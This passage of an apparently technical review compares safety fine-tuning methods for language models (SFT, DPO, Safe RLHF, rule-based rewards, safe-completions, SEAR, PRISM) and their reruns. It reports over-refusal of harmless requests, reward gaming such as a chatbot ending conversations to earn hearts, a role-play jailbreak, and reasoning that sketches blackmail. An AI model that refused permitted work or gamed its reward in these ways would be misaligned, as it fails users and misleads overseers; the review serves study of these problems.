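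Most of the damage in the table came from SFT. In this study, SFT trained the models to imitate HH-RLHF's chosen replies, which crowdworkers had sometimes picked only because the alternative was worse. An automatic toxicity detector rated 5.7% of the chosen replies as highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Li and colleagues think toxicity rose slightly after SFT because the models copied the chosen replies, toxic ones included, and then fell slightly because PPO or DPO pushed the models away from the rejected replies, which are usually worse. Without PPO or DPO, the models would still have had most of the losses on stereotypes and truthfulness, but only part of the gain on moral judgement. The loss on privacy came mainly from preference training.

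It is unclear how far these results carry over to other models, since both model families date from 2023 and are small by current standards. Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models because, they argue, larger models are not inherently more trustworthy, but they did not test any. OpenAI's results give a reason to doubt this. On TruthfulQA, the benchmark that Li and colleagues used for truthfulness, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but its smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The two teams used different training data and asked the questions differently, so model size is only one possible explanation for the difference between their results.

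Comparisons between model sizes within the study are also unreliable. Li and colleagues trained the two largest models with a learning rate 50 to 200 times lower than the smallest model's, so differences between them may reflect the learning rate rather than size.

For PPO, Li and colleagues used a public 6-billion-parameter reward model that ranked only 69% of held-out pairs correctly. A better one might have produced a safer policy. But DPO uses no reward model, and its results were close to PPO's, so this reward model can't be the main reason for the losses. The data are a likelier cause, since both methods used the same comparisons.

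### Preference training with and without SFT

Li and colleagues always ran SFT first, so their study can't show what preference training does on its own. In *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2024) examined four public versions of each of two Pythia and two Llama models: the base model, one with only SFT, one with only DPO, and one with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO data combined HH-RLHF with two other collections of helpful and harmless answers.

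The models continued 90,000 openings such as "Alex came out as genderfluid and", and a classifier identified the continuations that portrayed the person negatively. The table shows how many percentage points higher the rate of negative portrayals was for transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse people than for people who identified simply as men or women. Each figure has a margin of error of about 1 point.

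| Model | Base | SFT only | DPO only | SFT, then DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

DPO applied directly to the base model clearly narrowed the gap in both Pythia models, left it essentially unchanged in Llama 7B, and more than doubled it in Llama 13B. DPO after SFT never narrowed the gap, and widened it by about 3 points in Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B. Ovalle and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends critically on the starting model. This fits the formula for the best policy, which depends heavily on the starting policy.

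The result is harder to interpret because the classifier marked some continuations as negative that describe hardship and don't express contempt. In one, a bigender character fears being fired if her bosses find out. A model that generates such a story every time somebody comes out still treats one group differently, but the harm isn't the same as that of an insult.

### Larger and newer models

Developers of fully open models publish scores after each stage of training, which extends the comparison to much larger models. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes models trained from Meta's Llama 3.1, with safety as one of the target skills. For the version with 405 billion parameters, the average over six safety tests was 87.7 after SFT, 85.5 after DPO and 86.7 after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Over the same stages, the average on the other benchmarks rose from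 76.3 to 80.0. Preference training made this model more capable and, if anything, slightly less safe than it was after SFT.

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports a small safety gain from DPO for a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The model's score on HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, was 66.5 after SFT, 69.7 after DPO and 73.5 at the end of training. On WildGuard-Test, another safety test, DPO added 0.2 points, or three or four of the 1,725 items. On XSTest, which also penalises needless refusals, DPO lowered the score by 0.9 points. Version 3.1 later reached 89.7 on HarmBench, so the changes between the two versions raised that score far more than DPO had.

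Neither set of figures includes the base model, so we can't tell from them how much the whole process improved safety, only that DPO added little once SFT had taught the model to handle dangerous requests. A model that already scores 87.7 also has less room to improve than Li and colleagues' models had.

### One recipe, different base models

*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) gives a clear example of how much the base model matters. It used SFT to bring several models to almost the same refusal rate on harmful Arabic requests, then ran the same DPO step on each. The models included Llama and Qwen, which are general models, and ALLaM, which specialises in Arabic.

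| Model | Harmful requests refused: after SFT | After DPO | Harmless requests refused: after SFT | After DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 92.8% | 96.2% | 22.0% | 31.3% |
| ALLaM | 92.3% | 88.1% | 16.5% | 16.3% |
| Qwen 3B | 92.8% | 86.1% | 22.6% | 17.9% |

With every kind of request, DPO made Llama more cautious and Qwen less cautious. Most of the change in both models was a trade-off between harm and over-refusal. ALLaM lost some safety and gained almost nothing in return. Changing the order of the training examples moved the harm and over-refusal rates by less than 1 point, so data order doesn't explain the differences between models.

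In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found an even larger difference. They ran DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, always treating the safer answer in each pair as the preferred one, and then tested the models on AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions. Even with these safety-only labels, the model based on Mistral 7B gave safe answers only 45.2% of the time, and the one based on Llama 3 8B 78.3%, according to Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard 3.

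Xiao and colleagues report no scores from before DPO, so some of the 33-point difference may have existed already. But cutting the longer answer in each pair to the length of the shorter one removed most of the difference, raising the rates to 82.1% for Mistral and 87.3% for Llama. Their explanation is that a refusal and a harmful answer usually differ from the first few words, while ordinary DPO spreads training over the whole text. Mistral's low score was therefore due in large part to how the recipe used the data, not to a fixed limit of the model. The experiment did not measure refusals of harmless requests.

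### Who wrote the answers

Developers often have a stronger model write the preferred answers in preference data, because this is cheap and the answers are good. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this improves safety. They gave six base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families the same SFT, then ran DPO with answers to the same 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. They varied only the source of the answers and the method of choosing between them. They then sent each model 100 AdvBench requests and had GPT-4o grade the replies for harm from 1 to 5, counting a 5 as a successful attack.

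Attacks succeeded 54% of the time on average when GPT-4o wrote the preferred answers and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones. The average was 26% with the dataset's original human-labelled pairs, and 22% when a reward model chose the best and worst answers from a pool written by 11 models. It was lowest, at 14%, when a reward model chose the best and worst using only answers from the model being trained. This approach also had the lowest rate for each of the six base models.

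Wang and colleagues think that the pairs with GPT-4o were too easy to tell apart. A simple linear classifier could separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones almost perfectly, and the DPO loss dropped close to zero within the first few steps. The policy could apparently satisfy the objective by copying GPT-4o's style without learning what made an answer safe. The researchers looked for the distinguishing feature in a similar dataset, where people had chosen the preferred answers. Matching the answers for length, matching them for relevance to the prompt and removing odd formatting each lowered the classifier's success rate by at most 2 points, so the exact shortcut remains unknown.

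Errors in the labels may also have contributed. In every pair with GPT-4o, the trained model's own answer was labelled as the worse one. If that model had already refused a harmful request properly, DPO would have trained it away from a good refusal. The comparison between the pool of 11 models and the model's own answers avoids this problem, because a reward model chose between the answers in both. The averages there differ by 8 points, much less than the 40 points between GPT-4o's answers and the model's own. With 100 requests per model, the small differences for individual models, such as 30% against 27% for Qwen 2, could easily be due to chance.

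The measured success rate also depended on the judge. Wang and colleagues also counted an attack as successful whenever the reply contained no standard refusal phrase. By that count, 90% of attacks succeeded on the Mistral 7B v0.1 model trained on the human-labelled pairs, compared with 4% when GPT-4o was the judge. The model evidently seldom used a standard refusal phrase, but it also seldom gave a fully harmful answer.

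The paper's title refers to a contrast between safety and general ability. The source of the answers made almost no difference to general ability, but Wang and colleagues measured it on models they had trained with ordinary prompts, not on the safety-trained ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the safest models stayed useful, and it didn't test for over-refusal.

### Why the kinds of harm in the data matter

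A comparison shows only how its two answers differ. If a kind of harm never appears in the data, or appears equally often in preferred and rejected answers, the labels provide no training signal against it.

Some harms are hard to express as comparisons. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) studied prejudice against speakers of African American English. They showed models tweets in this dialect and versions with the same meaning in Standard American English, then measured how likely the models were to attribute various personality traits to each writer. Llama 3 8B associated the dialect with very favourable and very unfavourable traits, and Standard English with neutral ones. DPO and two other preference training methods left this pattern largely intact. Training three times as long on HH-RLHF, or switching to PKU-SafeRLHF or a third dataset, also changed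 it little. Mistral 7B started with a different pattern, which also persisted.

Annotators compare answers to the same prompt, but this prejudice shows up as a difference between answers to two different prompts. Neither answer needs to look objectionable by itself. Barnhart and colleagues acknowledge that they updated only a small set of added weights, and that training the full models might have changed more. They also tested Meta's own chat version of Llama 3, which had much more training. Its pattern was flatter, but it had a new bias in place of the old one, associating almost all traits more strongly with Standard English.

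Preference training can greatly amplify even a slight bias in the labels. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara and Rumi (2026) planted a bias towards a certain attribute in preference labels, and DPO raised the probability of that attribute in the model's answers from about one half to 0.96. The formulas from earlier sections show that a small bias can be enough. Suppose annotators choose the answer with some trait 58% of the time when everything else is equal. Under Bradley-Terry, this corresponds to a reward gap of 0.32. With β = 0.1, the value that both Li and colleagues and Ovalle and colleagues used for DPO, the best policy multiplies the trait's odds by e^(0.32/0.1), or about 25. A trait that appeared in half of the answers before training would then appear in 96%.

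A mild preference for replies that agree with the user, or that follow the latest message, could therefore become a strong tendency. This would fit the rise in privacy leakage that Li and colleagues found. Their data included judgements about harm, but the annotators had no particular reason to think about confidential phone numbers. Real training runs normally amplify a bias less than this calculation suggests.

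Safety labels can have side effects. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) measures whether a model prefers faithful summaries to unfaithful ones at different stages of its training. At the DPO stage, this preference dropped sharply for texts on safety-related topics and barely changed for others, and the later reinforcement learning stage did not restore it. The model probably learned to avoid dangerous content in general, even when a user only wanted an accurate summary of it. A test that counts harmful answers would miss this loss or even record it as an improvement.

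The same reasoning applies to rewards that contain no human preferences. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward a chat model for good reasoning but not for avoiding toxic text. The model's toxicity on one test rose from 17.7% to 31.4%.

Anthropic's red-teaming dataset is large, but it covers harms unevenly. In a sample of attacks labelled by reviewers, the most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, dishonest behaviour and bullying. Ganguli and colleagues found no attacks that asked for malicious code, although their models had learned some Python. In informal tests, they also found that the RLHF model would produce offensive text if asked to play a malevolent character, a type of attack missing from the released data. Because the crowdworkers' choices in these conversations also served as training labels, the models had received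 little or no direct training against either problem, and a good score on the common topics would not have revealed this gap.

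## Controlled comparisons of combined and separate safety rewards

A few teams have trained several policies from the same starting model with different safety rewards. Most also changed something else, such as the example answers or the prompts, and only some measured over-refusal.

### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

The best-known results come from Safe RLHF. Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 example instructions. They chose it partly because it gives both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompts, which makes improvements easy to see. Three rounds of training produced Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

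The team wrote its own test because it knew of none that covered both helpfulness and safety. The test combined new prompts for the 14 harm categories, prompts from public datasets, and a tenth of the prompts that researchers had written to attack the models. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. People and GPT-4 also compared the models' answers in pairs. The table gives Beaver-v3's lead over Alpaca in Elo points and, in brackets, the share of comparisons that a model with that lead should win.

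| Judge | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 364 (89%) | 238 (80%) |
| GPT-4 | 245 (80%) | 268 (82%) |

Beaver-v3 also gained a lot on helpfulness, so its safety gains can't have come from refusing everything in a few words. But two of the test's three parts consist of safety prompts, and the researchers did not measure over-refusal, so the results don't show how Beaver-v3 treats harmless requests that sound dangerous. The test may also slightly overstate the trained models' performance, because the other nine tenths of the attack prompts were available for training and came from the same researchers.

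More importantly, Alpaca had no preference training, so ordinary RLHF with a single reward model might also have removed much of the harm. Dai and colleagues compared the two approaches in several further experiments with the data from the first round.

### Labels, multiplier and new prompts

In one of these experiments, crowdworkers gave a single overall preference for each pair of answers instead of separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness. The team trained an ordinary reward model on these labels and ran PPO. In GPT-4 evaluations, the resulting policy was clearly more helpful than Alpaca, but its gain in harmlessness was much smaller than Safe RLHF's.

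Crowdworkers also agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness (69.0%) and safety (66.5%) separately than when they gave a single overall preference (61.7%). If all workers made mistakes independently and equally often, these rates would mean they were right about 81%, 79% and 74% of the time, respectively. When the researchers checked samples of the work, they agreed with at least 90% of the separate labels but less than 80% of the single overall labels. These differences are good evidence for separate labels because they don't depend on the later training. Some of the extra disagreement over the overall preference probably reflects different priorities rather than carelessness.

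The comparison between the trained policies is harder to interpret. The single-label policy may have been less harmless simply because its annotators leaned towards helpfulness. A fairer test would have used single-label annotators who were told to put safety first, and compared the policies at equal helpfulness.

To test the Lagrange multiplier, Dai and colleagues kept the separate reward and cost models but gave cost a fixed weight. Weights of 5, 10 and 100 improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness, and weights of 0.01 and 0.5 did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but GPT-4 still rated Safe RLHF's improvements higher.

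In theory, the best fixed weight would have done as well as the multiplier. Dai and colleagues argue that the multiplier's adjustments during training helped, and they may have. But the best fixed weight could also lie between the ones they tried, and they trained only one policy per weight, so chance could explain some of the difference. They could have checked by running PPO again with the weight fixed at the value where the multiplier settled.

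A third experiment replaced the cost model with a plain classifier of safe and unsafe answers and used its raw output as the cost. Harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF, probably because a classifier doesn't learn which of two unsafe answers is worse and so rewards the policy little for moving from a very harmful answer to a mildly harmful one. Safety models that score one answer at a time, as DeepSeek-R1's does, may share this weakness, although DeepSeek-R1's safety model was trained on far more varied data than a first round of Safe RLHF provides.

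Dai and colleagues credit the new attack prompts with making the models more harmless, but they report no second round without them, so the prompts' contribution is unknown. In that round they also tightened the limit on average cost, made the multiplier adjust four times as fast, and cut by three quarters the weight of a term that made the policy imitate Alpaca's example answers. Each round also added fresh labels and more training, which might have helped on their own.

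The attack prompts probably made it harder for the cost model to distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones. Its accuracy was 95.6% in the first round, 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third. The crowdworkers' figure of 2.45% is therefore better evidence than a low cost score would be, but it measures the effect of the whole programme. The experiments on the programme's individual parts cover only the first round.

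### More safety data in Llama 2

For Llama 2, Meta varied the amount of safety data instead of the reward. It trained six versions with about 900,000 helpfulness examples each and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of roughly 100,000 safety examples. Meta describes this as a test of the RLHF stage, but it started from pretrained Llama 2 and followed the Llama 2 recipe for supervised fine-tuning.

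Meta's safety and helpfulness reward models then scored the answers. With more safety data, the average safety score rose and the worst answers gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed the same. Meta suggests that helpfulness didn't fall because the model already had enough helpfulness data.

But when Meta's staff talked to the models, those with more safety data seemed more cautious, so the company also trained a classifier to detect over-refusal, meaning refusals of legitimate requests for irrelevant safety reasons. The model with all the safety data refused only about 0.05% of ordinary helpfulness prompts. Refusals were far more common on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had designed to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack" (a sweet). The rate rose with the amount of safety data on both sets.

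The two findings are compatible. Refusals in one of every 2,000 ordinary conversations can't noticeably change an average helpfulness score, but they may repeatedly affect the same users, such as people who work with medicines or explosives. A stable helpfulness score is therefore weak evidence that safety training has no drawbacks.

Meta also compared two development versions of Llama 2-Chat, one trained with hostile prompts in the RLHF stage and one without. The hostile prompts raised the safety scores and left the helpfulness scores about the same. This comparison does test reinforcement learning, but the safety scores came from the same kind of model that had supplied the safety reward in training. Neither experiment includes a policy trained on a single combined reward, so they show that safety data can work well with two reward models, but not that two are better than one.

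### Rules against human rankings

OpenAI's test of rule-based rewards comes closer to a direct comparison. Mu and colleagues trained three policies of about GPT-4's size. The first had an ordinary helpfulness reward and no safety data. The second had one combined reward model, trained on the helpfulness data and on ratings of answers to risky and borderline prompts. Annotators who knew OpenAI's safety policy well gave these ratings. The third had the helpfulness reward plus a separate safety reward, which a language model calculated from written rules.

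Researchers on the team graded some of the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Automatic graders assessed the models on XSTest and on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

| Reward | Unsafe answers, graded by people | Harmless requests refused, graded by people | Unsafe answers, WildChat | Harmless requests refused, XSTest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
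| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 30.7% | 0.5% |
| Combined, human ratings | 0.0% | 15.3% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| Helpfulness plus rules | 2.7% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 0.5% |

Training with the rules removed most of the unsafe answers and added few refusals, while training with the human ratings removed nearly all of them but added many more refusals. The WildChat figures come from the same kind of rule-based grading that supplied the reward, but Llama Guard 2, an independent classifier from Meta, ranked the models in the same order, with rates of 14.3%, 1.2% and 4.8%. Scores on four tests of general ability hardly differed.

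Mu and colleagues sum up the results with an F1 score, which combines the share of answers without unsafe content and the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse. In the human grading, the policy with rules scored 97.1 and the policy with human ratings scored 91.7, which supports their claim that rules give a better balance. But the helpfulness-only policy scored 95.8, even though it gave unsafe answers to almost a third of the WildChat prompts. One likely reason for its high score is that the human-graded set contained 283 harmless prompts and only 70 that called for a flat refusal. A developer who considers one dangerous answer worse than several needless refusals might reasonably prefer the policy with human ratings, despite its having the lowest F1 score.

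It would be more informative to compare the methods at equal safety, and the team's experiments with a smaller policy nearly allow this. That policy used about 0.5% as much computing power as the large one. (The appendix seems to have swapped two column headings, so the figures below follow the description in the main text.)

| Reward for the smaller policy | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused |
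| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness only | 15.1% | 4.4% |
| Combined, human ratings | 0.7% | 24.7% |
| Combined, plus rules | 3.8% | 8.3% |
| Helpfulness plus rules, fitted weights | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Helpfulness plus rules, large hand-set weights | 1.4% | 12.3% |

Rules with large hand-set weights made the policy almost as safe as the human ratings did, with half as many needless refusals. Adding the rules to the combined reward model cut refusals by two thirds, but unsafe answers rose by 3 points. OpenAI got a better trade-off here from a separate safety score than from its combined reward model.

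The separation may not be the reason, however. The rules penalise every needless refusal directly, whereas the human ratings contained too few examples of bad refusals, and the team only partly fixed this. A combined reward model trained on rankings derived from the same rules might have worked just as well. Mu and colleagues doubt this because they think such a model would lose some of the rules' detail, but their comparison doesn't include one.

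The example answers also differed, since the policy with rules started from SFT on ideal replies written by a language model. Without this SFT, the rules still made the policy safe, but it refused more. With the SFT but without the rules in the reward, the policy was only moderately safer than the helpfulness-only policy. The safety gain therefore came mainly from the reward, and the example answers mainly helped prevent needless refusals.

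Policies also refused less when a larger language model did the grading, while safety stayed about constant. The smallest grader judged 44% of the individual yes-or-no questions correctly, and the largest 94%. Training with a higher ratio of dangerous to harmless prompts made the policy safer and more prone to refuse. Most differences in the tables are too large to be measurement noise. However, each figure averages five checkpoints from near the end of training, and these averages don't measure how much the results would change in a new run with a different seed.

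In a result relevant to ordinary RLHF, the smaller policy's rate of unsafe answers fell from 28.9% after SFT for helpfulness to 15.1% after PPO, although neither stage included safety data or unsafe requests. Mu and colleagues suspect that the model learned to be polite from the helpfulness data, and that politeness and safety go together. A helpfulness reward can in theory make a policy less safe, but this reward model was trained without dangerous requests, so nothing in its training particularly favoured complying with them.

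### Safe-completions against refusal training

A year later, Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI trained two versions of a reasoning model similar to o4-mini, with the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training. They trained one with OpenAI's earlier method, which rewards the model for correctly deciding whether to refuse, and the other with safe-completions, which multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score to calculate the reward. They also compared o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training.

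Three to five outside reviewers assessed each pair of answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour. They used their own judgement of safety and did not see OpenAI's policy.

| | Refusal version | Safe-completion version | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers judged safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged the more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

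The rest of the helpfulness comparisons were ties. In the matched pair, the number of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe also fell by a third. Reviewers thus found the new version much more helpful and at least as safe, which is encouraging for a method meant to reduce the conflict between helpfulness and safety.

This comparison does not test the product rule, because the two versions also had different supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The new example answers alone might have produced much of the gain in helpfulness. The reward also changed in other ways, such as giving credit for helpful refusals. To isolate the effect of multiplying the scores, OpenAI would have had to keep the new SFT and both scores and compare the product with an alternative such as a weighted sum.

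Yuan and colleagues also used a language model to grade four answers to each of about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts. Among the matched versions, the safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, whose purpose could be innocent or harmful. It was about equally safe on plainly benign and plainly malicious prompts, though slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit acts. Its helpfulness score was slightly higher on benign and dual-use prompts and more than 1 point higher, on a 4-point scale, on malicious ones.

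The large gain on malicious prompts comes partly from how the scale scores refusals. A flat refusal scores 1, a refusal with safety advice scores 2, and concrete safe alternatives score 3. Since the new training taught the model to write refusals with advice and alternatives, its score would rise even if it refused the same requests as before. The judges also scored helpfulness only for safe answers, so the averages for the two versions may cover somewhat different prompts.

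The team measured over-refusal only indirectly, reporting helpfulness on benign prompts but no refusal rate. On 620 biology prompts, including harmless questions that look dangerous, the new version matched the old one on safety and scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. Either fewer needless refusals or better-written refusals would explain that gain.

The paper provides stronger evidence on the severity of the remaining failures, which a count of unsafe answers would not measure. In the biology tests, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The matched versions shifted in the same direction.

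From o3 to GPT-5 Thinking, the released models, safety improved by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, more than in the matched pair. But GPT-5 Thinking also had a different architecture, different training data and greater general ability than o3, so the matched pair is better evidence of the training method's effect.

### Adding users' reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained three versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, using separate helpfulness and safety reward models with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. They added a third reward for answers that users of Meta's chatbot would mark with a heart, with a weight of 0 in one version, 0.1 in another and 0.3 in the last.

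Users give hearts to about one in 1,000 messages, and seldom to refusals. The model that predicted hearts therefore sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. Filtering unsafe examples out of its training data barely helped, so the team relied on the safety reward to counteract this bias.

In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, hearts increased by 9.7% with the lower weight on the new reward and 28% with the higher weight. The average helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16% respectively, and the safety score fell by a similar amount in both versions. The version with the higher weight also learned to end conversations for no reason, because people often give hearts to friendly goodbyes. "Bye" appeared in 2.8% of its messages, compared with 0.7% without the new reward.

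Safety declined here despite the separate safety model, for two plausible reasons. First, with fixed weights, each new reward reduces safety's share of the total, which fell from 30% to 23% at the higher setting. Second, the team applied the safety reward only to hostile prompts and the heart reward only to prompts from real users, so no safety score offset the heart reward. A Lagrange multiplier would have raised the weight on safety as safety declined, but only if the safety model had also scored the users' prompts.

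Han and colleagues did not train a version with a combined reward, so their study doesn't show whether a combined reward would have done worse. They also did not measure over-refusal. Since the new reward discouraged refusals, the lower safety scores might have come with fewer needless refusals as well as more harmful answers.

### Different rewards for reasoning and answer

Reasoning models offer another way to keep rewards separate. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) argue that these models often settle on a refusal first and then use their reasoning only to justify it. Their method, SEAR, trains the model to explore the harmful interpretation of a prompt before deciding whether to refuse.

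On harmful prompts, SEAR gives two opposing rewards. If m is the harm score that an automatic moderation tool assigns to a text, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

- reward for the reasoning = the smaller of m(reasoning) and 0.3
- reward for the final answer = 1 − m(answer)

The cap of 0.3 is there so that the model has no incentive to make its reasoning more and more harmful. On harmless prompts, the model gets a reward for helpfulness instead.

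Kim and Kumar trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters in three ways. An ordinary version received only the safety reward for its answers. A second version received the sum of both rewards for the whole text. In the third, SEAR, each reward affected only its own part of the text. The researchers tested how often each version resisted two kinds of automated attack. They also measured over-refusal directly by testing how often each version answered harmless prompts that sound alarming, taken from XSTest and two similar tests.

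The combined score for safety and compliance was 0.892 for the ordinary version, 0.910 for the summed rewards and 0.930 for SEAR. SEAR also gave safer answers than the other two when attackers wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning for it. The improvement is modest, and its reliability is hard to judge because the researchers trained each version four times and averaged the weights into a single model, which reduces noise but hides how much the runs differed. The combined score is also lenient towards models that do well on only one of the two measures. It is a quadratic mean (the square root of the average of the two squared rates), so a model that refused everything and resisted every attack would still score 0.71.

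During development, when the researchers summed the rewards without further adjustments, the reasoning became steadily more harmful. This harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts and made the answers to them less helpful. When the researchers stopped training on examples whose answers were already fully safe, the reasoning became less harmful again, which they had not intended. Training was stable only with separate rewards for the reasoning and the answer.

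SEAR does not test whether separate helpfulness and safety scores are better than a combined one, because all three versions score safety on harmful prompts and helpfulness on harmless ones. The model's reasoning can also be harmful even when it refuses. In one published example, the reasoning includes the start of a plan to blackmail someone with explicit images. DeepSeek-R1's safety reward penalises such reasoning, and a developer who lets users read the reasoning could hardly use SEAR.

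### Separate policies

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, go further and train a separate policy for each reward. They argue that combining several rewards into one number makes conflicting goals compete within every training step, producing a compromise that serves none of them well. Their method, PRISM, trains one policy for helpfulness, one for safety, and one that imitates unhelpful or unsafe answers. All three use the same language model, each with a different learned prefix. For each new token, PRISM takes a weighted sum of the first two policies' scores and subtracts a multiple of the third's.

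The formula for the best policy suggests that this difference is smaller than it sounds. Suppose that the helpfulness policy has reached its optimum, π_ref · e^(h/β), and the safety policy π_ref · e^(s/β), leaving out the constants that make the probabilities add up to 1. Mixing them equally means multiplying their square roots, which gives

π_ref · e^((h + s) / (2β))

This is also the best policy for a single reward that averages the two scores, so any advantage of PRISM must come from easier training or from the policy that imitates failures.

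Liang and colleagues tested the method by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They compared the resulting model with policies trained on the sum or the product of the same two rewards. The table gives average helpfulness and harmlessness scores on two sets of test prompts.

| Method | Alpaca: helpful | Alpaca: harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful | PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless |
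| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 3.03 | 3.49 | 4.79 | 6.34 |
| Product | 3.02 | 3.48 | 4.79 | 6.34 |
| PRISM | 3.17 | 3.65 | 4.86 | 6.36 |

PRISM leads on every measure, but only very slightly on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has more dangerous prompts. The scores appear to come from the same reward and cost models that guided the training, so they may partly reflect errors in those models that the policies learned to exploit. The researchers did not measure over-refusal or report scores for the model before training. A developer can change PRISM's weights without retraining, which would be useful for a service with different safety requirements for different users, but the researchers demonstrated this only for tool use.

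Adding the helpfulness and safety rewards worked almost exactly as well as multiplying them, which suggests that the product rule alone does not explain OpenAI's results with safe-completions. But helpfulness and safety seldom conflict on ordinary instructions, so the two rules would usually favour the same answer. They are more likely to differ on dual-use requests, such as OpenAI's question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge, where the most complete answer is also the most dangerous.

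## Reruns and re-evaluations of the reported gains

Researchers who say that they have replicated a result may have done any of four things:

- Rerunning a method means repeating the training with the same code, data and base model but a new seed.
- Re-testing means giving new prompts, or new judges, to the finished model that the original team released. This checks the measurement but not the training.
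- Using a method as a baseline means training it to compare it with a new one. The people who do this usually hope that their own method will win.
- Repeating an idea on other models shows whether the gain depends on the original base model.

Dai and colleagues published Safe RLHF's code, data and models, so other teams can rerun it. Five follow-up studies from 2024 and 2025 re-tested its models or trained new ones with its method, but none is a full rerun. Two came close. Chittepu and colleagues started from the public code but used newer base models and left the safe-or-unsafe terms out of the cost model's loss. Peng and colleagues kept the original base model, reward model and cost model, and repeated only the reinforcement learning, five times with different seeds.

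The RePO paper compared Safe RLHF with its own method, RePO, which ignores negative costs. The sets of prompts were selected by the starting model's average cost, to show the weakness of a limit on the average. At the end of training, about a third of the 128 answers in each batch were still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with only a few under RePO. The result supports the paper's theory, but it can't confirm Safe RLHF's published gains, because the prompts were different.

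### New tests of the released models

Peng and colleagues also downloaded the model from Safe RLHF's first round and a model trained with SACPO, the DPO variant that handles helpfulness and safety in separate stages. Both started from Alpaca-7B. For a second comparison, they trained all the methods themselves on the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) also tested a released Safe RLHF model in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* The table gives the percentage of answers that each judge considered safe. "Before" is the model with SFT only.

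| Tested by | Base model | Test prompts | Judge | Before | Safe RLHF | SACPO | RePO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peng and colleagues | Alpaca-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF | Safe RLHF's cost model | 44.0 | 90.6 | 80.7 | 96.1 |
| | Alpaca-7B | 100 from PKU-SafeRLHF | GPT-4o | 48 | 81 | 69 | 94 |
| | Alpaca-7B | About 420 from other tests | GPT-4o | 18 | 44 | 57 | 67 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | PKU-SafeRLHF | Safe RLHF's cost model | 41.6 | 76.7 | 53.7 | 91.5 |
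| | Llama 3.2 3B | 100 from PKU-SafeRLHF | GPT-4o | 37 | 73 | 35 | 86 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | About 420 from other tests | GPT-4o | 18 | 40 | 23 | 64 |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama 1 7B | PKU-SafeRLHF | Safe RLHF's cost model | 46.5 | 89.6 | – | – |

In the two studies, Safe RLHF's cost model classifies nearly the same share of the released model's answers as safe. But the average cost was −12.5 for Peng and colleagues and −6.6 for Xu and colleagues. They may have used different versions of the cost model or different settings for generating answers. Either way, readers can't compare average costs across papers.

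A safety rate of about 90% is compatible with the original paper's figure of 2.45% harmful answers, because that figure was for Beaver-v3, the third-round model, and came from human judges on other prompts. Although the first-round model's safety improved, it was slightly less helpful than Alpaca according to Safe RLHF's reward model.

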